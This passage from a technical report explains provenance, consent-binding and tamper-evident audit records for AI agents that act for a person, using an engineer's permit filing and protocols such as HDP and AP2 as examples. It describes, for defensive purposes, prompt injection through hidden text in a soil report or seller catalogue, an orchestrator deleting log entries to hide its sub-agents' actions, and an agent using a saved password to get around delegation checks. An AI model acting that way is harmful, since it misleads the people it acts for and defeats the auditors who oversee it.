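That rival is the Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP). Dalugoda (2026) first described it in the paper *HDP* and revised it in October in the specification *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*. HDP keeps a signed record of what the person asked for and how each agent understood the request. Dalugoda compares an agent that drifts from its instructions to an intern who goes out for a coffee and comes back with a pound of beans. Access checks would not catch this mistake if every agent stayed within its permissions.

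An HDP token for Ana's project would contain:

- **Header:** a token number, the times of issue and expiry, and a session number.
- **Principal:** an identifier for Ana, which can be a pseudonym.
- **Scope:** her request, preferably in her own words, and the tools and data she authorised.
- **Chain:** an entry for each hop, with the agent's identifier, the time, the hop that led to it and a summary of what the agent took its task to be.
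- **Signature:** a digital signature on Ana's request and the rest of the original token.

Each new entry also gets a signature covering the original signature, all earlier entries and the new entry. If somebody changes the orchestrator's entry, its signature no longer matches, and neither do the signatures on later entries.

One party, the issuer, makes all these signatures with a single key, so an auditor can check the whole chain years later, offline, using one 32-byte public key. The agents themselves sign nothing, so an entry for the calculation agent proves that the issuer recorded a hand-off to it, but not that the agent took part or even received the task. The issuer must also be reachable whenever an agent adds an entry, which is awkward when the agents belong to different companies.

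Whoever controls the key can rebuild the entire chain, including Ana's request, which is a more serious problem for accountability. The issuer can be a system acting for the person. If Ana's firm runs that system, a valid token proves only that the firm recorded an approval in her name. If Ana and the firm disputed who approved the wall, the firm would be vouching for its own evidence. AIP has a similar weakness at the start of the chain, where a system can sign the authority block for the person, but each later agent signs its own hand-offs. Dalugoda plans to offer optional signing by individual agents.

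The October revision also changed HDP's purpose. In the original paper, agents checked the token before acting and rejected it if it had expired or belonged to another session. Alan Karp, a reviewer, objected that this created a second access control system alongside the service's own, giving attackers another target. Dalugoda now forbids services to use the token when deciding whether to allow an action. If the token is missing, the service should not block the request, but an auditor should note the absence later. HDP also has no attenuation, because its entries record actions rather than grant permissions.

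| Design | Who signs or seals each hand-off | Can an agent narrow its grant by itself? | Can the city refuse an action because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Authorization server | No | Yes |
| Delegation Capability Tokens (proposal) | The agent handing over authority | Yes | Yes |
| AIP | The agent handing over authority | Yes | Yes |
| HDP, October version | Issuer | No | No |

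Dalugoda assigns responsibility recursively, so whoever delegates a task answers for what the recipient does with it. An agent that starts a hundred sub-agents would be "accountable for all of them". This is a sensible way to trace a chain backwards, but an agent has no licence to lose and no money to pay, so the tracing must continue until it reaches Ana or her firm.

### When the chain crosses organisations

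The city has its own computers and no prior agreement with Ana's firm. Reece separates two problems this creates. First, the city must get the firm's public key, which technology can handle, for example by having firms publish their keys in a standard place. Second, the city must establish that the key belongs to the real firm. No protocol can remove this second step, because somebody has to connect a key to an organisation for the first time. After that, the firm can sign each new key with the old one, so the city need not repeat the check.

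For each request, the city must then check whether the agent may perform this kind of action and whether Ana is entitled to perform it on this project. If the city checks only that the agent may file revisions, someone could get the agent to revise another engineer's permit. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Under Reece's requirements, both checks must pass, and no agent along the way can change the name of the person it acts for.

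Reece also wants the city to be able to decide without contacting Ana's firm at that moment. Contacting the firm takes time, fails if its server is down, and reveals to the firm when and where its agents act. The document sets out requirements but does not propose a design.

### Stopping agents that are still running

Suppose Ana notices the wrong friction angle at 16:10, while the filing agent holds a token valid until 17:00. She needs to revoke the token, which means cancelling it before it expires. If the city checks tokens without contacting her firm, it will not know that she has revoked this one.

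One remedy is for the city to regularly download a signed list of cancelled tokens. If a new list arrives every ten minutes, a cancelled token could still work for up to ten minutes. Reece requires a limit on the list's age, so the city can refuse requests when its copy is too old. AIP relies mainly on tokens that should last less than an hour, and its first version has no working revocation system. HDP omits revocation by design because its tokens grant nothing. Dalugoda describes another proposal, the Intent Provenance Protocol, in which agents check a registry every five seconds by default and should check again just before a high-stakes action.

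The right method depends on the action. A live check with Ana's firm would be too slow for hundreds of small tool calls. But a delay of a few seconds hardly matters when filing a permit, so the city has good reason to run the check there despite Reece's general preference.

Cancelling token 1, Ana's grant to the orchestrator, should also cancel tokens 2, 3 and 4. This is easy if each token carries the whole chain and the city checks every link against the list. If a server issued the tokens separately, it has to record which token each one came from. Revocation only prevents the city from accepting further requests, so if the agent filed the package at 16:09, Ana has to ask the city to withdraw it.

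### The state of the standards

Most of these designs are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless renewed. A draft gains standing when an IETF working group adopts it.

The WIMSE group on workload identity adopted the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), and by September a working-group version had replaced the original. Its authors come from companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. The draft describes an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, which combines existing standards instead of inventing a new token. One of its authors argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the field has "an assembly gap" rather than a standards gap.

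It remains unclear whether the parts of AIMS fit together. At a WIMSE meeting in June, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said it "feels more like shopping list of standards" and that the relationship between WIMSE and OAuth was unclear (IETF, 2026). Another participant asked the group to make sure it covered chains of agents. In August, Carleton (2026) of Anthropic proposed *Workload Authorization Grant*, a version for platforms that host many agents. It gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns, so an old log entry cannot later appear to refer to a different agent.

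Work on OAuth's "act" field continues separately. In June, Prasad and colleagues (2026) submitted *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which defines six ways to preserve a chain across exchanges that differ in how much of the chain they disclose. The OpenID Foundation published South's white paper on these problems in 2025. The framework by South and colleagues shows how the foundation's login standard could help.

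Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) defines a new protocol for agents to gain access to services, with several modes depending on how many parties take part in the decision. It reached version 11 in September and remains an individual draft. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) extends OAuth for agents that deal with people by phone or text message, where the usual login page is unavailable. That draft expired in April 2026. A vendor's claim to support AAuth is therefore ambiguous unless the vendor specifies whose draft it supports.

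### What a valid chain does not prove

A valid chain of grants is good evidence that the holder of the first key authorised a class of actions and that nobody widened the permission afterwards. It does not show that Ana wanted the particular action an agent took. The calculation agent had permission to write to the project folder, so every signature and scope check would pass even though it wrote 38 degrees instead of 28.

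HDP could help an investigator find such an error afterwards by comparing Ana's request with each agent's summary. But an agent that writes its own summary may record "calculated wall using soil report" and leave out the number. Dalugoda recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway through which the agent reaches its tools, write the entry instead. A gateway can record the agent's actions more reliably, but someone still has to judge whether Ana would have wanted them.

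The agent may also have followed somebody else's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The soil report could contain an instruction in white text to use 38 degrees. The calculation agent would follow it under valid authority from Ana, and the chain would look the same as if the agent had made a mistake. Dalugoda states that HDP does not detect or prevent prompt injection, and Reece leaves it out of scope. Attenuation is still useful, because the attacker gains only the calculation agent's permissions.

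An action can also end up in the wrong person's record. Suppose one agent works for both Ana and her colleague Ben, who are both allowed to edit the same drawings. If the agent changes a drawing for Ben but records the change under Ana's token, Ana will appear responsible, and the entry will look valid because she has permission to make that change. Dalugoda's rules prohibit this, but HDP can't detect it.

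A valid chain may also be missing hops. The original HDP paper said that removing any entry would break the signatures. The October specification corrects this, stating that an agent can delete entries from the end and the shorter chain still passes verification. An orchestrator could use this to hide what its sub-agents did. An agent can also pass on a task without recording the hand-off.

Tokens that grant authority, such as Biscuits, protect better against deletion. If the orchestrator deletes the last grant, it is left with only the authority it already had. The city also keeps its own copy of each chain it receives, which the orchestrator cannot edit. Dalugoda accepts that where such tokens are used, they are a better record of the authority agents exercised. They still cannot reveal a sub-agent that used another agent's credentials.

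All of this assumes that the agent can file only with a delegation token. If Ana's password is saved in the browser that the filing agent uses, the agent can log in as Ana and file the package without one. Reece points out that the requirements for delegated authority don't apply in that case. The firm has to keep Ana's credentials away from the agent, and the city has to refuse them from any agent it can recognise.

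## Binding a person's consent to one specific action

A valid delegation chain can show that Ana let an agent file the retaining wall's permit package, but several versions of that package may exist by the time the agent files one. The city needs her signature on the version it received to know that she agreed to that version.

### Standing authorisation and approval of one action

Ana could consent to the soil data purchase by signing either a standing authorisation, such as "the soil data agent may spend up to $500 on soil data today", or an approval of one action, such as "pay Northside Borings $420 for borehole report 7".

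By signing the standing authorisation, she set those limits and accepted the risk that the agent would choose badly within them. She cannot later deny that she permitted a $420 purchase, but she can truthfully say that she had never heard of the seller. If she signed for the specific purchase, she adopted that seller, price and report. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) makes the same distinction. A consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 approves a budget, but not every choice the agent makes. The open standard it describes records the terms an agent accepts before buying and halts riskier choices until a person approves them.

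A standing authorisation is reasonable for cheap purchases that Ana can return. It can't replace her seal on the drawings, because the seal certifies work she has examined, and the drawings may not exist yet when she signs the authorisation.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Payments have some of the most detailed rules for both kinds of consent. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, are now standardizing it.

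AP2 relies on mandates, signed statements of what a person allows an agent to do. A checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what they may charge. Either can be closed, covering one finished purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose. Some older descriptions, such as PayPal's, use the version 0.1 names Cart, Intent and Payment Mandates.

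If Ana is present when the agent buys the borehole report, the purchase goes like this, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs a file that lists the items and the price. This file is the checkout.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and puts the hash of the signed checkout in each.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, shows Ana the contents. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
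4. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent gives the seller the token and the checkout mandate. The seller checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the latest checkout it signed.
6. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the money.
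7. The seller and the processor each return a signed receipt.

In simplified form, with a shortened hash, the records look like this:

```
Checkout, signed by seller     borehole report 7, $420
                               hash: 7f3a...
Checkout mandate               checkout_hash:   7f3a...
Payment mandate                transaction_id:  7f3a...
                               payee:           Northside Borings
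                               amount:          42000 USD cents
Payment receipt                status:          Success
                               reference:       hash of payment mandate
```

If the agent tries to use this payment mandate for a $480 checkout, the hashes differ and the payment fails. The receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate, so an investigator can link the payment to the approval. If a check fails, the receipt contains an error code instead of a confirmation.

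In a dispute, the investigator recomputes each hash and checks each signature. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats records that pass these checks as evidence of what the user and the companies saw, but doesn't specify how to decide the dispute or how long to keep the records. A card company may never receive the records, since card payments don't routinely carry information about what a consumer authorised. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

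Instead of requiring the user's own key, AP2 allows the agent provider, the company that supplies the agent, to sign the user's mandates with its key once the user has approved. The sample open mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* carries a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1". As with an HDP token that Ana's firm issues, a mandate signed by the provider proves only that the provider recorded her consent.

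### When the user is absent

People will often want an agent to buy something while they are away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying shoes once their price falls below $100 and buying two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent must first state its interpretation of the request, and the user must confirm it and authenticate.

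The user then signs open mandates, which contain the agent's public key and limits such as a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its private key and presents both sets. The seller and the payment companies check the purchase against the user's limits. A thief who copies only the open mandates can't use them, because the closed ones need the agent's signature.

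In AP2's sample, the open mandate lets the agent spend up to $200 at one named seller and expires after an hour. The agent spends $199. The user signed the limits, but the agent chose the specific purchase and signed for it. If the user dislikes what arrived, the record shows that they permitted a purchase of this kind, but not that they wanted this one.

Every limit needs a rule that a computer can apply. A price is easy to check, but somebody would have to translate "near the main stage" correctly into something like a list of seat sections. If a seller can't tell whether a purchase meets the limits, it can return an error, which brings the user back to approve the final purchase. This is a sensible fallback because the user approves one specific action, rather than the seller relying on a standing authorisation that may not cover the purchase.

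Version 0.2 doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so Ana would have to authorise the soil data agent directly instead of authorising the orchestrator and letting it delegate.

### Using one approval twice

Programs often retry when they receive no reply. If the seller's reply gets lost, the soil data agent may submit the same $420 mandate again, and its signature will still be valid. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) examined this problem at eBay before version 0.2 came out, in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. They found that AP2 required signatures and expiry times but did not require anyone to reject a mandate on its second use. It also did not strictly tie a mandate to the intended seller at the moment of payment. Someone who found a mandate in a debugging log could replay it or redirect it to another seller that used the same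 payment processor.

Lan and colleagues propose a verifier that stands between agents and sellers and makes two more checks. One concerns the context of the request, which the verifier summarises as a hash:

H = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

The symbol ‖ means joining the values end to end. The signed mandate contains H, and the verifier recomputes H from the request it receives. If the merchant has changed, the two values of H differ.

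The other check uses a nonce, a value that each mandate may use only once. The verifier looks up the nonce in a register and adds it in a single indivisible step, so if two copies of the mandate arrive together, only one can pass.

In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks. Adding only the nonce stopped repeated payments to the same seller, and adding only the context hash stopped redirected payments. Using both stopped every attack. Checking took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second. The perfect score is unsurprising because the attacks were exactly what the two rules forbid and the seller was simulated. The more useful result is that neither rule is enough alone. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't stop an attacker who tricks the agent into obtaining a fresh, valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

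*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against replay. A related weakness remains: when the user is absent, an agent can sign several different closed mandates under one open mandate. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* tells the agent not to sign another unless it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to. The main duty therefore falls on the agent, even though the same document treats every agent as a potential attacker and assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection.

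Developers can reduce the risk by letting ordinary code, rather than the language model, control the agent's key, as AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests. But a seller can't easily tell whether a developer has done this. A compulsory check by the payment companies would be safer.

### Keeping a running total

Suppose that Ana's orchestrator has a $500 budget and gives ten sub-agents a $100 grant each. Every grant obeys attenuation, the rule that authority may only narrow, because $100 is less than $500. But together the grants allow

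10 × $100 = $1,000

which is twice what Ana approved. None of the sub-agents needs to cheat, and each payment can pass every signature and scope check.

The orchestrator could give each sub-agent $50 instead. Total spending could then never exceed $500, and nobody would have to track it. But an agent that needed an $80 report couldn't buy it, even if the other nine had spent nothing.

The alternative is a shared ledger. Let B be the budget, R the amount already committed and a the new request. The ledger accepts the request only if

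R + a ≤ B

and then adds a to R. Five $100 purchases bring R to $500. The sixth would bring it to $600, so the ledger refuses it.

AP2 has a budget rule of this kind for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly. Whoever checks a payment must add up the earlier ones. This works if one company sees all the payments, but if the sub-agents pay through different companies, each company may see only part of the total.

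Limits for individual sellers don't solve the problem either. Dakota's developer guide *Get a mandate's remaining budget* warns that a program that reads only those limits could schedule payments beyond the agent's overall limit. Dakota also subtracts scheduled payments from the remaining budget before they go out, since that money is already committed.

A ledger can still allow overspending if it checks the balance and updates it in separate steps. Suppose $5,000 remains and two agents each request $4,000 at the same moment. If the ledger checks both requests before it deducts either amount, it approves both, and $8,000 goes out.

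### Provable Authority

This example comes from *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a protocol from the identity company ChainIT. The protocol prevents the error by reserving money "atomically", meaning the ledger checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. One $4,000 request succeeds and leaves $1,000, so the other fails.

The reservation is one part of a longer procedure, which begins with a versioned record of who in an organisation may authorise what, for which purpose and up to what limit. In the paper's main example, Jane, a finance director, may approve payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver for anything above $25,000. She may also let an agent pay approved cloud-services suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. If the company changes these limits, it adds a new version and keeps the old one, so an investigator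 can see what Jane was allowed to do on the day of a payment.

An old grant doesn't prove that Jane still has authority, so the protocol checks the current status of her authority just before anyone acts on the grant. As with the city's checks for cancelled tokens, a recent signed copy of that status may be enough for a routine payment, but a new payee or an irreversible transfer requires a live check.

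After reserving the money and collecting any approvals it needs, the system issues a credential for one exact transaction. The credential contains the transaction's hash and lasts seconds or minutes. The software that connects to the bank, called an adapter, recomputes the hash from the payment instruction, marks the credential as used and submits the payment. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the adapter must find out before trying again.

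The agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice without asking anyone. If it proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier, Jane and a second authorised person must both approve the same hash. Their approval covers only that payment and leaves the agent's $5,000 limit unchanged. If somebody changes the supplier's bank account after Jane approves, the hash changes and both people must approve again. Each approver must also have their own authority to make the payment, so approval from a junior employee without that authority doesn't count.

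For Ana's purpose, this is better than a set of separate grants because it connects each payment to a current grant from a named person and enforces the total. But the paper describes a company's own design and reports no tests. Banks don't generally accept the design's credentials, so each payment system needs an adapter, and everyone must trust ChainIT's keys and status service. Blackburn and colleagues also list remaining risks, including approvers who collude or who believe a false invoice.

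### If somebody swaps a sheet

Ana needs to approve the exact contents of her permit package. Suppose it has three sheets, and her software hashes each one and combines the results into a package hash. As a toy rule, it multiplies each sheet's hash by the sheet's number, adds the results, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Signing the package hash with the toy RSA key from earlier, with public key 33 and 3, shows what happens if the filing agent replaces a sheet after she signs.

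| | Sheet 1 | Sheet 2 | Sheet 3 | Sum | Package hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana signs | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 + 10 + 21 = 37 | 4 |
| Agent files | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6 + 18 + 21 = 45 | 12 |

Ana's signature is still 16, and the city recovers a hash of 4 from it. The package the city received hashes to 12, so verification fails. If Ana also signed the list of sheet hashes, the city can see that only sheet 2 changed.

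The agent can't repair the signature unless it has access to Ana's private key.

The city and Ana's firm must also hash the data in the same form. If the portal re-saves a drawing before checking it, the hash will probably change even though the drawing looks the same. Payments have the same problem because "420" and "420.00" give different hashes. Blackburn and colleagues therefore specify details such as number formats, date formats and field order. Anything outside the hash can change without affecting it, so if a drawing loads an image from another file, the package hash must include that file too.

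### When the screen shows one thing and the key signs another

The hash can't protect Ana from a computer that displays one package and signs another. Security researchers call this the "what you see is what you sign" problem, after a 1998 paper by Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen. If malicious software controls her laptop, it can show her the correct drawings while sending the hash of altered ones to her key. When she approves, the altered package gets a valid signature.

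A hardware key like the one that holds Ana's private key doesn't solve this problem by itself, because if it receives only a hash, it can't show which drawings the hash came from. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after altering a web page that its staff used to approve transfers. The page showed a routine transfer, but the staff were signing a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

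A trusted display is a screen that the laptop's software can't alter, such as one built into the signing device. The device receives the whole transaction, shows the important details, calculates the hash itself and signs only after Ana presses a button. This works well for a payment because "Northside Borings, $420" fits on a small screen. EU payment rules similarly require the authentication code to be linked to the specific amount and payee.

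Forty sheets of drawings won't fit on such a screen. Ana could instead open the package on a second computer, have it calculate the hash, and compare the result with the hash shown on her signing device. An attacker who controlled only her laptop could no longer deceive her.

AP2's trusted surface is weaker than a separate device. AP2 forbids language models from controlling it, but it can be part of the same application as the shopping agent. Aviv and colleagues treat accurate display as a requirement that a system may fail to meet. A separate wallet or the phone's operating system would usually be safer, because an attacker who took over the agent's application could not change what the wallet or operating system displayed.

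A user can sign a bad request even when the screen displays it accurately. In one attack that Aviv and colleagues describe, an attacker manipulates what an agent reads before it drafts the mandate. For example, text in a seller's catalogue might lead the agent to choose the wrong item or write looser limits. The trusted surface then shows exactly what the agent drafted, and the user may sign it. This was one of eight high-risk threats among the 48 they catalogued. They demonstrated all eight on a test system they built because no complete public AP2 deployment was available.

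Ana may also see the right document and miss an error in it. Suppose the calculation sheet already gives the friction angle as 38 degrees, instead of the 28 in the soil report, when she reviews the package on a trusted display and signs it with her hardware key. The agent files exactly that package, and every check passes. The signature proves that she adopted a sheet with 38 on it, but not that she compared the number with the soil report, because the hash depends only on the package's contents and not on how carefully she reviewed them.

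## Keeping records that cannot be altered unnoticed

When the retaining wall leans into the neighbour's garden a year later, an investigator will want the records of what Ana and her agents did on the day of the filing. Ana's firm holds most of them, and by then it has a reason to change them. An ordinary log file offers little protection, because anyone with an administrator's password can edit it.

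A firm can always edit files on its own computers, but cryptography can reveal the edit if somebody outside the firm holds a small piece of evidence from before the change.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format for agents that works this way. The rule is

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record N−1)

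Software writes each record in a standard form before hashing it. With shortened hashes, part of Ana's log might look like this:

```
record 1   14:02  calculation sheet saved    previous: none
record 2   15:40  Ana approves package       previous: 8b1d...  (hash of record 1)
record 3   16:09  package filed              previous: e407...  (hash of record 2)
```

If the firm edits record 1, that record's hash is no longer 8b1d and doesn't match the hash stored in record 2. If the firm then corrects record 2, the hash of record 2 changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 3. To hide the edit, the firm has to rewrite every later record in the chain.

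The firm can easily rewrite the chain, because a laptop can recompute a million links in seconds and the new chain will pass every check. Sharif's format lets agents sign their records, but this doesn't help if the firm controls the agents' keys. The rewrite is detectable only if someone outside the firm's control has a copy of the chain's latest hash from before the rewrite. For example, if Ana's client received the 32-byte hash by email on the evening of the filing, rewriting that day's records would produce a hash that doesn't match the one in the email.

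Sharif also requires an agent that crashes to add a record of the gap when it restarts. Agents that work at the same time must keep separate chains, and the orchestrator's record of each hand-off identifies the new chain. Someone investigating Ana's filing would therefore have four chains to check, one for the orchestrator and one for each of the three sub-agents.

### Merkle trees

Proving that a single record is in a hash chain can require disclosing many others. Suppose the city trusts the latest hash in a chain of a million records and wants proof that Ana's approval is among them. The firm must hand over her approval and every record after it. At a kilobyte each, those records could total nearly a gigabyte, and disclosing them would expose the firm's other business.

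A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, makes the proof much shorter. Software hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. As a toy rule, it can combine two hashes by adding the left one to twice the right one, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder:

```
                  root 27
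                /         \
             24             18
            /  \           /  \
           6    9         4    7
      record 1  2         3    4
```

Suppose record 3 is Ana's approval and the city already has the root, 27. The firm gives the city record 3 and only two other hashes, 7 and 24. The city hashes the record and gets 4. It combines 4 with 7 to get 18, then 24 with 18 to get 60, which leaves a remainder of 27, matching the root. If somebody had altered the approval so that it hashed to 5, the same steps would give 29.

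The city has learned nothing about records 1, 2 and 4 except some hashes. The proof also grows very slowly, because each new level doubles the number of records but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold

2^20 = 1,048,576 records

so proving that one record is among about a million takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes.

### Transparency logs and receipts

The city still needs a root that Ana's firm can't replace unnoticed. A transparency log provides one. It is an append-only record, usually a Merkle tree, whose operator signs each new root. When the firm submits a record, the operator adds it and returns a receipt containing the short proof and the operator's signature. Ana can keep the receipt for her approval herself. If the firm later loses the record or denies that it existed, she can use the receipt and her copy of the record to show that it was logged.

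The operator must also prove that it only adds records. Suppose the log grows from four records to eight, and the four new ones combine to 10. The new root is the remainder when 27 plus twice 10, or 47, is divided by 33, which is 14. Anyone who kept the old root needs only the 10 to check that the new tree contains the old one unchanged.

A dishonest operator could keep two trees and show one to the city and the other to a court. Each would look consistent on its own. People who rely on the log can detect this by comparing the roots they have received. If they find two different signed roots for a log of the same size, the operator's signatures prove that it cheated.

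Web browsers have depended on such logs for years. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for Google's websites and others. Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, and Chrome now rejects public website certificates without evidence that they were logged. A log lets a website's owner discover a bad certificate, though it does not stop an authority from issuing one. Ana could similarly search a log of approvals for any in her name that she never gave, but the log only helps if someone searches it, and a busy engineer may not.

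### Who should write the records

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft at the IETF, is the most complete plan for combining these parts for agents. Under this plan, the person's software, the agent and the outside service would each record their own part of an interaction, so that nobody has to trust a single observer.

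In one example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To get a refund, she has to find out which of the three agents went wrong. Her agent's log can show what it asked for, but not what the agency's agent then asked of the airline.

An agent's record of its own conduct is useful for finding faults, but it cannot settle a dispute with an outsider, because the outsider would have to trust the agent or the company running it about that conduct. The agent's signature on the record proves only that the agent made the statement. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an independent auditing service to put the records into a standard form, sign them with its own key and register them with a transparency log. They also want services to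 record the request they received rather than the agent's description of it.

The draft proposes four types of record:

- **Interaction records** cover exchanges with people, such as prompts, approvals and refusals, as well as conversations between agents.
- **Action records** cover what happened at the point where an action took effect, such as the city's portal accepting a file.
- **Delegation records** cover who gave authority to whom, and within what limits.
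- **Authorization transition records** cover each change in what an agent may do, including approvals, narrowing, revocation and expiry. Replaying them in order shows what the agent was allowed to do at any moment, which is especially useful for an agent that runs for weeks.

To connect records from different organisations, each request carries a shared audit context. This includes a trace ID, which is the same for the whole job, and a parent ID, which identifies the event that led to this one. It also identifies the agent that is acting and the person it acts for. A simplified action record for the filing looks like this:

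```
event_id:          act-3
trace_id:          ruiz-wall
parent_id:         int-2          (Ana's approval)
type:              action
actor:             filing-agent
on_behalf_of:      ana.ruiz
operation:         file-permit
delegation_chain:  ana.ruiz, orchestrator, filing-agent
```

The city can write this record without access to the firm's logs because the context arrives with the request. But if one service along the way drops the context, the records on either side can no longer be linked. In a comment on the plan, the engineer Kieran Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on delegation chains in which a hop uses a cookie or an API key instead of OAuth. Such hops are common, so this is a serious gap.

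The draft is also inconsistent on some basic points. In one place the agent generates the action records, and in another they come from the boundary where the action took effect. This matters because an investigator can rely on the city's account of a filing far more than on the filing agent's. Kühlewind and Birkholz also define the "sub" field in tokens as the user, but their sample token puts the agent there. They describe the field names as placeholders, so later versions may fix this.

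### Authentic records and records that existed

Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on two kinds of evidence about a record. Remote attestation is evidence of which software was running, and how it was configured, when a system produced the record. Transparency is evidence that the record existed, with the same content, when somebody registered it.

For remote attestation, they use RATS, an architecture the IETF published in 2023. Suppose a server runs the software that records Ana's approvals. A chip in the server hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. A verifier compares the hash with that of the approved version and issues a signed result, which the server can attach to its records. If somebody has installed a modified recorder that invents approvals, the hashes differ. Remote attestation checks only the software and is separate from a professional's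 attestation that the wall is safe.

For transparency, they use SCITT, another IETF architecture, designed to track software and other goods through supply chains. The recorder signs a statement, and a transparency service registers it and returns a receipt.

A record can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A modified recorder can register an invented approval within a second, and the receipt will correctly prove that the record existed at 15:40, even though nobody gave the approval. An approved recorder may also produce a genuine record that the firm never registers, which lets the firm discard the record unless it helps them. Consequential records need both kinds of evidence, although the draft leaves the choice to whoever sets up the system.

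Remote attestation is weaker when the firm under investigation owns the server. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue attached equipment to the memory of servers with Intel chips and extracted the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge evidence that the approved software was running. An outside party should therefore run the recorder for the most important acts, much as many places require the notary, rather than the signer, to keep the journal.

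### Reconstructing Ana's filing

With this architecture in place, an investigator who searches for the trace ID "ruiz-wall" might find these records:

| Time | Recorded by | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Firm's chat system | Interaction | Ana asks for a permit package |
| 09:06 | Firm's authorization server | Authorization transition | Orchestrator receives Ana's grant, valid until 17:00 |
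| 09:10 | Orchestrator | Delegation | Soil data agent may spend $500 until 12:00 |
| 10:20 | Northside Borings | Action | Sells borehole report 7 for $420; hash of report |
| 12:00 | Firm's authorization server | Authorization transition | Soil data agent's permission expires |
| 13:50 | Orchestrator | Delegation | Calculation agent may use the project folder until 15:00 |
| 14:02 | Firm's file storage | Action | Calculation agent saves a sheet; hash of sheet |
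| 15:40 | Signing screen | Interaction | Ana approves package c91e... |
| 15:41 | Orchestrator | Delegation | Filing agent may file the package until 17:00 |
| 16:09 | City portal | Action | Receives package c91e... from filing agent |

The hashes at 15:40 and 16:09 match, so the city received the package that Ana approved. The investigator asks the seller for its copy of the soil report, checks it against the hash from 10:20 and finds a friction angle of 28 degrees, but the sheet from 14:02 has 38. The seller is therefore not at fault, and the error arose inside the firm before Ana saw the package. The delegation records show that the calculation agent was working under authority that came from her.

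The investigator may also learn something about how carefully Ana reviewed the package. If the signing screen recorded opening it at 15:38, she spent at most two minutes on forty sheets of drawings, which is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. A longer time would be much weaker evidence of careful review, because the package may have been open while she was at lunch.

The records show that somebody used Ana's credential at 15:40, but not that she was at the keyboard. Neither the records nor her signature can show whether she checked the angle, and the records don't show why the agent wrote 38. Only two of the ten records come from outside the firm. For the other eight, the investigator depends on receipts and on any evidence that the firm's recorders were working properly.

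### The attempt to set up a standards group

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the IETF to form a working group on this, called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). Birkholz circulated the proposed charter on 20 May in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026). The group would standardise the architecture, the record formats and how requests carry the audit context. It would not write auditing policies or compliance rules, so it would not decide which actions need a human's approval or who must answer for them.

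Two days later, Kühlewind (2026) submitted *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to test whether a new group is worth forming. She expected about 100 people. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason. Thomas Fossati, an engineer at Linaro, had already warned in May that the plan covered much of the same ground as at least four existing groups, including those for OAuth, SCITT and RATS.

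By September, Kühlewind and Birkholz had broadened the proposal to a general auditing system for complex software, with AI agents as the main use. They dropped "AI" from the May title, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They also added an option for each agent to run its own record store and exchange records with the agents it deals with. This is easier to set up, but they acknowledge that the records are weaker evidence because the company that runs the agent also keeps them.

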